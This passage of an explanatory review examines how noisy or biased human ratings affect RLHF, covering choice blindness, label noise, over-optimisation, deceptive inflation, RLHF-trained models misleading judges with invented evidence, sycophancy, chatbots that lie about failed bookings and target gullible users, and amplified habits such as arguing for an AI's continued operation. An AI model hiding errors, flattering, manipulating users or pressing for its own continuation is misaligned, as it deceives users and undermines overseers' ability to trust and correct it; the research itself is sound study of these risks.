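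A more basic problem is how the study identifies inconsistent raters. It sorts the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and measures how much each person's scores vary within a theme. It then divides this by how much that person's scores vary across random sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict how the person will score a prompt. But Li and colleagues chose prompts that range from mild to severe, so a rater who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones will look less consistent than one who gives every prompt about child harm a score near 100.

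This could also explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter. People who treat a whole theme as unacceptable will give it high scores that vary little. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence that unstable answers bias the results towards permissiveness. They may be right, but the data can't rule out the other explanation. They didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

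### Choices swapped in secret

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues tested whether people keep track of what they chose. They asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped some of the choices. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and often explained confidently why they had picked a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

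Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick with 50 online workers. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from a dataset that Anthropic released for RLHF. After some choices, Wu showed them the response they had selected, alone on a new page, and asked why it was better. Four times per person, Wu showed the rejected response instead. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

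In one case, a participant picked a response explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this second response as specific and accurate.

The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, and Wu's analysis of the explanations is evidence that they weren't. In 34.5% of the swaps, people gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen, even though a different one was in front of them. In 21%, their reasons fitted the swapped response, and in 35.5% the reasons were too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it". Some people may also have noticed the swap without saying so.

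A person can have a good reason for picking one of two unfamiliar texts and still forget which one they picked. A shopper might not notice that someone had swapped the jam in her bag for another brand, even though she would choose her original brand again tomorrow. A researcher has to offer the same choice again to find out whether it was random, which Wu lists as future work. The swaps also happened after people had chosen, a step that ordinary rating tasks don't have, so the 91% is not an estimate of how many training labels are wrong.

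This small, single-author study is good evidence that most online workers won't object to a swap in a set-up like this one, because the effect is very large and agrees with earlier experiments on faces. It is weak evidence about the exact rate, since Wu's margin of error (86% to 94%) treats the 200 swaps as independent when each participant contributed four, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Language models did the first sorting of participants' explanations. Professional raters, who often have both responses on screen throughout, might catch more swaps.

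Developers can use AI judges, as the makers of Olmo 3 did, but some language models also accept choices they did not make. Wu told fifteen models, in a neutral tone, that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in between 4.1% and 33%. Most of the models could check their earlier answer and reasoning in the conversation. When their first answer had been only a letter without reasoning, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen, in one case from 1.5% to 51.7%. The abstract describes this as a general effect, but six models still almost never accepted the false claim.

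Pressure changed the models' choices far more often. When Wu correctly told the models what they had chosen but said that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The result matters most where someone can argue with the AI judge. In ordinary training, the judge compares each pair of responses once and nobody disputes its verdict.

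### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by reversing a random share of about 160,000 comparisons from the same Anthropic dataset and training two small models on the result. Wu measured the damage by the average *margin*, which is how much higher the model scores the response that people preferred. The smaller model's margin fell by half when 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's fell by half when 33% were wrong.

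Accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score, hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the damage. In the smaller model, accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of this gap, because it shows that random errors make a preference look weaker long before they reverse it. Suppose 90% of raters prefer response A to response B, and 30% of the labels are then reversed at random. A now wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. The difference in scores falls from 2.2 to 0.66, but A still scores higher.

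This is partly reassuring, since developers care a lot about which response is better. But the reward models also got worse at picking responses. Wu had each one choose the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, and used the model trained on the original labels to check the choice. The benefit of choosing shrank as the labels got worse and disappeared when half were wrong. Even then, the model trained on those labels gave its chosen responses higher scores as it had more to choose from, a small example of the over-optimisation covered in a later section.

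Errors do more harm if they are concentrated on close calls. In Wu's test, reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is worrying because the three-day retest found that people also change their minds most on close calls. But Wu's test is harsher than real life because it reversed every close comparison, whereas raters with no opinion would get about half of them right by chance.

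### Tired or distressed raters

A rater's answers may also change during a day's work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or suicide for hours, may start to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Their paper proposes an audit and contains no data on raters. The evidence of strain they cite comes mostly from content moderation, and they say there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses.

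The proposal is useful because it shows when extra data would help. Suppose 20% of comparisons come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. This raises the overall preference for that response by 0.20 × 0.15 = 3 percentage points, for instance from 50% to 53%. The effects would tend to cancel out if strain pushed different people in different directions, but if it pushes them all in the same direction, the 3-point shift remains no matter how many comparisons a developer collects.

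Shared working conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Both examples use invented numbers, since nobody has measured these effects in RLHF.

To check for such shifts, an auditor would look at whether a rater's choices change during a session and whether those changes follow recent exposure to distressing material. That requires knowing who made each choice, when they made it, and what else they had been reading, which companies rarely publish. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot study that instead measures how comforting the responses from three versions of a public model are. Even if it finds the pattern they predict, it won't show that strained raters caused it.

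### Whether more data and better statistics are enough

One reply is that statisticians already know how to handle noisy human answers. A reward model can estimate how reliable each rater is and how difficult each comparison is, and large samples will average out the remaining noise. On this view, someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and it is reasonable to train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree with this last point when the choice varies because the rater weighs legitimate considerations differently. They object that a single noise model does not distinguish answers that express a weak preference, which developers should keep, from answers that express none, which they should discard.

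The 68% agreement in the three-day retest has at least two possible explanations. Ignoring ties, people might have an 80% chance of choosing their favoured response each time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), or they might have completely fixed preferences in 36% of comparisons and choose at random in the other 64% (0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68). In the first case every answer contains some information about their preferences, and in the second nearly two-thirds contain none. Asking a third time wouldn't help to distinguish the two cases. If people were asked four times, they would give the same answer every time in 41% of comparisons in the first case and 44% in the second, so it would take a lot of data to tell which was right.

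This may not matter much for a reward model that only has to rank responses for the average person, since random answers make the majority's preference look weaker without reversing it. It matters more if developers want to know how strong a preference is, or to train a system on one individual's answers.

Larger samples average out some inconsistencies but not others, and the PluriHarms data contain an example of each. Two equivalent prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app. About 22% of raters gave them scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49 because the individual differences cancelled out. For the two reactor prompts, a similar 24% of raters had gaps that large, but the averages were 80 and 65. Adding more raters would measure that 15-point gap more precisely without removing it.

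A richer statistical model can correct for such a gap but, as with the defaults in raters' choices, it needs evidence beyond the original answers. Reworded, reordered and repeated questions supply some of that evidence fairly cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and estimate that a 5% repeat would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

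How developers should use the results is less clear. In PluriHarms, dropping raters who contradicted themselves would also have meant keeping the stricter half of the raters, perhaps because strict rules are easier to apply consistently. Until someone shows that filtering raters produces a better reward model, it seems safer to use these tests to find questions that need rewriting than to decide whose answers count.

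## What happens when a system is trained to win approval

A few badly wrong ratings barely change the average in a survey. They matter more in training, because training searches for responses that score well, and that search will find bad responses with inflated scores. Suppose a reward model judges 99 responses in 100 correctly but gives the hundredth, a bad one, a higher score than any good response. Someone using it to estimate a chatbot's average quality would hardly notice. But a developer who generates 16 responses to each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one would end up with a bad response 15% of the time. With 64 responses this rises to 47%, and with 256 to 92%.

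This procedure, *best-of-N sampling*, is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. Optimising too hard, whether by this method or by reinforcement learning, can make the responses worse even as their scores keep rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

### Over-optimising a reward model

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know how good the responses really are, and asking people about enough of them would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a "gold-standard" reward model stand in for people. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised against those, and used the gold model to check the results. Both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning could lead to over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true quality followed a simple curve:

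gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.5, quality peaks when d is about 2.7. When d reaches about 7.4, the whole gain is gone, and further training makes the model worse than it was before training.

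Training without a separate reward model does not solve the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on the comparisons, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for response length did not help and may have made things worse. Reward models can easily come to rely on length. Even the one Wu trained with half the labels reversed tended to score longer responses higher.

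How far developers can safely push depends on how much data they have. Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for this, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their simplified model, the most that training can add to true quality is

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is how much responses vary in quality, K is the KL divergence that developers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the limit. Developers should therefore let K grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because beyond that they risk over-optimising. Extra data also has steeply diminishing returns. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by just under 40%.

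The rule closely fitted the results of experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons and much smaller models learned from the labels. But those labels were either correct by definition or contained only random noise, so the experiments did not cover mistakes that human raters share.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Even careful raters can all make the same mistake if none of them can see everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a short piece of code that keeps error messages out of the log. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same with or without that code.

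Some invented numbers show what goes wrong. Suppose the installation works half the time, and the user values a success at 6, no attempt at 0, and a failure with an error message at −4. A hidden failure is worse, at −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, so they value the log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

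| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and leaves errors visible | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 | 1 |
| Tries and hides errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = 2.4 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.2 |

Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide its errors, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. The raters are reasoning sensibly from what they can see, and hiring more of them wouldn't help, because they would all see the same log. Training favours honesty only if raters think an empty log means a hidden failure more than two-thirds of the time. If they knew exactly how the trained assistant behaved, they would realise that an empty log always meant a hidden failure, but Lang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect raters to know its behaviour that well.

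Suspicious raters cause a different problem, *overjustification*, in which the assistant goes to unhelpful lengths to prove that it did the work. Suppose that the log for another installation shows errors after a failure but is empty after a success. The assistant can prove that it succeeded by switching on detailed logging, but this produces pages of text that the user would rather not see. The installation works 80% of the time. A success with an empty log is worth 5, a success with a long log 4, a failure −5, and skipping the job 0. Trying without the long log is best, with an average value of 3, compared with 2.2 for trying with it. But if raters think there is only a 40% chance that an empty log means success rather than a skipped job, they value an empty log at 2. Trying without the long log then seems to be worth only 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6, so raters prefer the long log.

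More trusting raters don't fix this, because no level of trust makes the truly best option win in this example. If raters think an empty log means success 60% of the time, they value it at 3, and the assistant gets the best ratings by skipping the job, which always leaves the log empty.

Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If what raters see is fully determined by what happened, any behaviour that looks best to them but isn't must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the behaviour that is best. One remedy is to give the training algorithm information about what raters could see and what they believed about the rest. This led to the best behaviour in three of four small tests with a simulated rater, though the researchers attributed one of the three to luck. It also requires developers to know what their raters believe. Even then, ratings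 may leave out something important. For instance, if a successful installation looks the same with or without the error-hiding code, ratings can't show how much people object to the code.

### Persuading people of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing real people that it is right. In one task, the model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage available to them. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and had people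 judge the model's output from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which.

RLHF barely improved the model's accuracy, but people approved its output more often and judged it less accurately.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
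| Reading, human verdicts on this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence, including made-up statistics, was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being right, accuracy did improve and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

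The reading task was extremely hard to judge. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, and even before RLHF the evaluators' verdicts were wrong over 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the model was trained on one of the two rewards, they did worse than guessing. The programming reward was also crude, although it matched the students' verdicts almost as well as the students matched each other. Both language models were small and are now old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But the experiment is good evidence that RLHF can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate, even when nobody intends this. The problem may also be hard to detect. A method that almost perfectly identified faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it did no better than chance in this experiment.

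### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false or unwise. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues (2023) that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Sharma and colleagues also showed that a model could mislead people, but Wen and colleagues point out that the test prompt explicitly told the model to deceive them.

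In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that post-training had put too much weight on short-term signs of what people liked. This fits the theory, but it is a company's account of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment, so we can't tell from it how much each part of the training contributed.

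Shapira and colleagues worked out how a mild bias among raters can become a strong one in a model. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(s × reward), where s is how hard developers optimise, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add to 1. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction 62% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a reward gap of 0.5. Training raises the model's rate of agreement to 29% if s is 1, 65% if s is 4, and 97% if s is 10.

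Optimisation can amplify bias in either direction. If raters prefer corrections, it makes the model less sycophantic, and if the model never agrees with the user's false belief to begin with, there is no agreement to amplify. Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong answer or an unfounded challenge. They had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-N sampling then made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. But the researchers tested finished reward models, so their results don't show that biased raters caused the preference for agreement.

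Developers could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the gap and keep agreement at 20%. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Checking that raters agree with each other won't reveal the bias either, because a bias that raters share will pass that check, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out in discussing raters under strain.

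Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is stronger when people rate responses to their own questions, since someone with a false belief may like an answer that confirms it. They haven't tested this, but it matters for companies that train on user feedback.

### Training on users' reactions

A thumbs-up from a user costs a company nothing and shows what its customers like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated a company that repeatedly trains its chatbot on such feedback. They started with a small, safety-trained model and used other language models to play the users.

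The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When a flight-booking tool failed, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had worked or tried to talk the user out of the trip. As with the software log, the user couldn't see the error. In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree with even the most extreme opinions. When users described a strong urge to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and gave positive feedback when the chatbot supported them, it learned to encourage them.

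The researchers then made the last of these situations more realistic by having only a small minority of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot could use background information to infer whether each user was likely to be gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, it learned to target them and gave almost everyone else appropriate advice. This would be hard for a developer to notice, because a random sample of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including no gullible users. The trained models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

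Neither remedy they tried was reliable. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Using other models to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would. It does show that a developer can't rely on such people being rare, because a chatbot can learn to recognise them.

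### Models that write the options

Raters usually compare responses from the model being trained, so the model's habits determine what they can choose between. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed in *Alignment Tampering* that RLHF can therefore reinforce a habit that raters don't want. Despite the name, alignment tampering doesn't require the model to intend anything or to know that it is being trained.

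Researchers fine-tuned a model to answer prompts containing the words "can you" with either a helpful, safe response that kept mentioning "AI" or an unhelpful, harmful one that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. In 41% of the pairs, only the better response mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the worse one did. When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the keyword higher 79% of the time. But the labels recorded only which response ranked higher, not why, and a reward model trained on them gave the version with the keyword a higher score in 77% of such pairs.

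The researchers checked whether people would choose the same way by giving 20 online workers 50 prompts each, 1,000 in all, and asking them to pick the best and worst of four responses to each prompt. They discarded seven prompts for which a worker had picked the same response as both best and worst. In 36% of the rest, only the best response mentioned AI, and in 1.3% only the worst one did. This is unsurprising, since the alternatives were often harmful. The result confirms that people put up with an odd habit to get a better response, but it doesn't show that they like the habit or fail to notice it.

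Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation each raised the share of responses that mentioned AI from 19% to nearly 100%. Best-of-N sampling, which here meant choosing the best of 16 responses, raised the share from 20% to 60%. It also amplified more worrying habits, such as promoting Tesla, claiming that women are superior to men, and arguing for the AI's continued operation.

A habit spreads this way because the responses that contain it are better. When responses with and without the habit were about equally good, best-of-N sampling did not increase it, but when those with the habit were slightly better, it tripled from 11% to 33%. Four independent reward models that penalized the keyword still selected responses containing it, because the other responses were worse.

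Most of the defences they tested reduced the habit of mentioning AI but also limited gains in quality. One was to collect new comparisons from the improved model and train again. By the fifth round, this had greatly slowed the spread of the habit, but quality also improved more slowly. They also tried three reward model designs meant to be harder to exploit. With InfoRM and RRM, at most 59% and 67% of responses respectively mentioned AI, but the trained models beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time. With WARM, the trained model beat the original over 90% of the time but mentioned AI in every response.

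Detection worked only partly. The researchers looked for prompts where high-scoring and low-scoring responses formed two distinct clusters. This flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered model and 2 of 200 for an ordinary one, but over half of the flagged prompts were false alarms.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and the habit into their model, and they leave open whether such links arise in normal training. When they trained two ordinary models with the biased comparisons, the habit grew much less, from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. As some evidence that good and bad traits can come together unplanned, they cite Fulay and colleagues (2024), who found that reward models trained on data about truthfulness can have a political bias.

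### Changing the people who give the ratings

All the problems so far involve a gap between what people approve of and what they want. Training for approval could also close that gap in the wrong way, by changing what people want to match what they approve of. Armstrong and Mindermann's example of manipulative advertisements raises the same worry.

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users who asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The researchers admit that this set-up is unrealistic, but it shows how a system can learn to influence people's actions when doing so leads to higher ratings.

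There is also evidence that people's preferences can shift when someone misleads them about their own answers. Wu cites earlier choice-blindness experiments in which secretly swapping people's choices of faces affected their later choices, and secretly reversing their political answers changed how they intended to vote. The researchers deliberately tricked people, so these experiments don't show that a chatbot trained for approval would have the same effect. Current training methods also reward short-term results, so they do little to encourage a chatbot to reshape someone's values over months, though they do favour immediate gratification.

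Later ratings can't reveal this kind of harm, because someone who has come to want what a chatbot offers will sincerely approve of it. To detect it, developers would need to know what users wanted before they tried the chatbot, or compare users with similar people who never used it.

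## Question formats, interviews and incentives

Training exploits errors in people's answers, so how developers ask for those answers matters. Developers can prevent some errors by changing the question format, interviewing people, asking for their reasons or removing the incentive to lie. None of these methods prevents every kind of error, and there is little evidence for some of them.

### Choosing a question format

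Raters can compare two responses or give each one a score. Comparing removes errors that come from raters using the scale differently. Suppose Ravi gives two responses 10 and 5 out of 10, while Ines, who avoids extreme scores, gives them 8 and 5. They disagree about the scores but would choose the same response. But a comparison can't show that both responses are bad.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) tested how much raters' scoring habits harm a model trained on their scores. The raters were language models playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a CEO. The researchers trained another model to predict the raters' scores, and corrupted a growing share of the ratings it learned from. Random errors did the least damage. Scoring consistently too high or too low did more, and squeezing all scores into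 the range from 2 to 8 did the most. Shifting or squeezing scores doesn't change which response a rater puts first, so asking raters to compare responses should avoid the worst of this damage.

Evidence from real people doesn't show whether scores or choices are more reliable. Some people gave unstable scores in PRISM and others made unstable choices in the three-day retest, but the tasks were too different to compare fairly. A better test would show the same people the same responses in both formats, and repeat each format after a delay.

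Developers must also decide whether to ask for one overall score or separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and tone. An overall score doesn't show how the rater weighed these qualities. Separate scores make the weighting explicit, but someone still has to choose the weights. Sprejer and colleagues had ten AI judges each score one quality, then trained a model to combine the results. The model explained 58% of the variation in simulated raters' overall scores, compared with 50% for a simple average of the judges and 35% for the best single judge. Harmlessness was among the qualities that contributed least, so a system trained on overall scores might learn little about avoiding harm, although the result may only mean that few of the responses were harmful.

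A "no opinion" option is meant to catch non-attitudes. It should distinguish "these are equally good" from "I can't tell". If a rater finds the responses equally good, the reward model should learn that the gap between their scores is small. If the rater can't tell, developers should leave the comparison out or find someone with more knowledge. The option also gives raters paid per item an easy way to skip hard questions, which could leave the reward model with little data where more is most needed.

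Asking raters how confident they are helps if their confident answers are more reliable. They were in the three-day retest, where participants repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones. AISI suggests that developers could give less weight to a rater's hesitant answers, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The second method requires some questions with known answers. Neither method helps when a persuasive response has made everyone sure of something false. Raters also have little reason to report their confidence honestly unless their pay depends on it, as it does under the scoring rules covered in a later section.

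Giving raters more time should reduce mistakes caused by rushing, but it means collecting fewer answers. AISI cites research suggesting that people should decide quickly on both very easy and very hard choices, presumably because the easy ones don't need more thought and the hard ones don't benefit from it. A little extra time may not help much anyway. In a study by Wen and colleagues, students spent slightly longer on programs a model wrote after RLHF than on those written before it, and still approved more of the faulty ones.

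Asking raters for reasons before their verdict makes it harder for them to click without reading, and shows how they understood the task. Reasons that people give afterwards are weaker evidence, because Wu's participants readily explained choices they hadn't made. But giving reasons first could distort the verdict by favouring considerations that are easy to put into words.

Discussion lets a rater point out something the others have missed. AISI cites a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues as evidence that discussion can have an outsize effect on a group's accuracy. But discussion also makes people's answers less independent. If one forceful person persuades four others, the developer gets five matching answers that contain little more information than one. Collecting private ratings before and after the discussion would show how much people changed their answers.

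### Repeated items and pooled raters

Repeated questions let developers estimate how often raters make mistakes, even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose raters see the same two responses twice and make the same choice 80% of the time. Assume that they have a real preference, that they are equally likely to slip in either direction, and that a slip on one occasion doesn't affect the other. If e is the chance of a slip, a rater repeats a choice either by being right twice or by being wrong twice:

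(1 − e)² + e² = 0.8

This gives e = 0.113, so about 11% of the answers are errors. Now take the majority verdict of three raters who have the same preference. It is wrong only if at least two of them slip:

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 0.035

Pooling three raters' answers therefore cuts the error rate from about 11% to about 3.5%, and pooling five cuts it to about 1.2%. A single rater who spends three times as long on each answer would need an error rate below 3.5% to be a better use of the same working hours.

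We can use the same formula to estimate how much weight to give confidence. If we ignore ties, the three-day retest implies an error rate of about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. The best way to combine independent answers is to weight each by the log-odds that it is right, so a strong preference should count for a little less than twice as much as a slight one.

But the first equation has another solution, e = 0.887. Raters who are wrong 89% of the time also agree with themselves 80% of the time, so we can't distinguish them from raters who are right 89% of the time by repeating questions. We have to assume that people do better than chance, the same assumption that ruled out the anti-rational Maya.

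That assumption fails when all the raters share a bias. Suppose that in one comparison out of ten, the worse response looks better to everyone, perhaps because it flatters the reader. In those comparisons, a single rater chooses the worse response 89% of the time and a majority of three chooses it 96% of the time, so pooling makes the error slightly more common. Across all the comparisons, the error rate falls from 19% with one rater to 13% with three, but no number of raters can bring it below 10%.

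Raters may also disagree because they want different things. In this example, two raters with the same preference would agree 80% of the time, and two with opposite preferences would agree 20% of the time. Suppose different raters agree 65% of the time. If s is the share of cases in which they have the same preference, then 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.65, so s = 0.75. In the other quarter of cases, they would disagree even if nobody made a mistake, and a majority vote would overrule the minority without correcting any error.

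The calculation can't show why the raters disagree. One rater may not know a relevant fact or may have misread the instructions. A developer could check by supplying the fact or clarifying the instructions and then asking again. If the raters still disagree, the disagreement is more likely to be about values.

### Interviews by a language model

An interviewer can follow up on an answer, unlike a fixed list of questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had a language model conduct the interviews, a method they call *generative active task elicitation* (GATE). They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and told it to ask the most informative next question. One version asked open-ended questions, another asked yes-or-no questions, and a third invented borderline cases for the person to judge. After an interview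 of up to five minutes, GPT-4 used the transcript to predict the person's answers to a set of test questions, which the person also answered.

The study had 388 participants and three tasks. GPT-4 had to predict which of 16 articles people would want to read, in which of 28 situations they thought it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which of 54 strings of text they would accept as email addresses. The email task is mostly about what people believe, since email addresses have an official standard. For comparison, some participants instead spent up to five minutes writing a description of their preferences, and in the article task, others labelled existing articles.

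The researchers measured how much each method raised the probability that GPT-4 assigned to people's actual answers, with more credit for methods that worked quickly. For articles, open-ended interviews significantly outperformed both written descriptions and labelled examples. They also significantly outperformed written descriptions for emails, and did about as well as them on the moral question. Much of the interviews' advantage came from speed. They were still generally ahead at the end of the five minutes, but not always by a statistically significant margin. When the newer GPT-4o made the predictions from the same transcripts, interviews were still ahead for articles but fell behind for emails, apparently because GPT-4o gave too much weight to careless answers.

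Interviews may help because people overestimate how well they have described what they want. People who wrote about their taste in articles rated how fully their descriptions covered it, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3 at first and 3.9 after they had seen the test articles. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. People also found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing.

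An interviewer may suggest the answer. Participants said the interviews raised considerations they hadn't thought of, which is useful if they would have cared about these anyway. But if people construct a preference when asked for it, the interviewer's choice of considerations may influence what they prefer. Li, Tamkin and colleagues checked for this by comparing the test answers of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had only written a description, and saw no shift.

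This is some evidence against large effects in one direction. But at most 30 people wrote descriptions for each task, so a shift of 10 percentage points on a single question could easily go unnoticed, and the comparison would miss cases where the interviewer pushed different people in opposite directions. The conversations were also short, and no company had trained the interviewer to produce a particular result. A study could test for influence by randomly assigning people to interviewers that raise different considerations and comparing their later answers.

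An AI interviewer can also distort the record through the topics it chooses. Mixtral, an open model the researchers also tested, learned that one person liked post-apocalyptic fiction and asked about little else. When the person asked to talk about running instead, it asked whether running could help people prepare for emergencies. Another model reading the transcript would get a distorted picture of this person's interests. Interviews also collect more personal information than clicks do, and the researchers warn that small amounts of it can reveal much more about someone.

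Interviewing simulated people would avoid the privacy problem, but it is a poor substitute for asking real people about their values. When Li, Tamkin and colleagues had language models play the participants, the results matched those from real people fairly well for articles and emails but not for the moral question. This is also a reason to be cautious about the simulated raters in Sprejer and colleagues' study.

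### Asking for values and reasons

A verdict such as "this response is inappropriate" doesn't tell a developer how to improve the response. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman therefore asked people what they pay attention to when they make a choice (*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, 2024). They count something as a value only if the person cares about it for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Being open is a practical requirement, but the wish for intimacy reflects a value.

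Researchers recruited 500 people who were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and wants to know what to do. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If someone replied with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, or about a time when they had lived by the value behind it. Each interview was meant to produce a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to. One participant's card was about helping the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience, and another's was about encouraging her to make her own choice. Even people who started with "Abortion is murder" could produce a card, and 97% of participants did.

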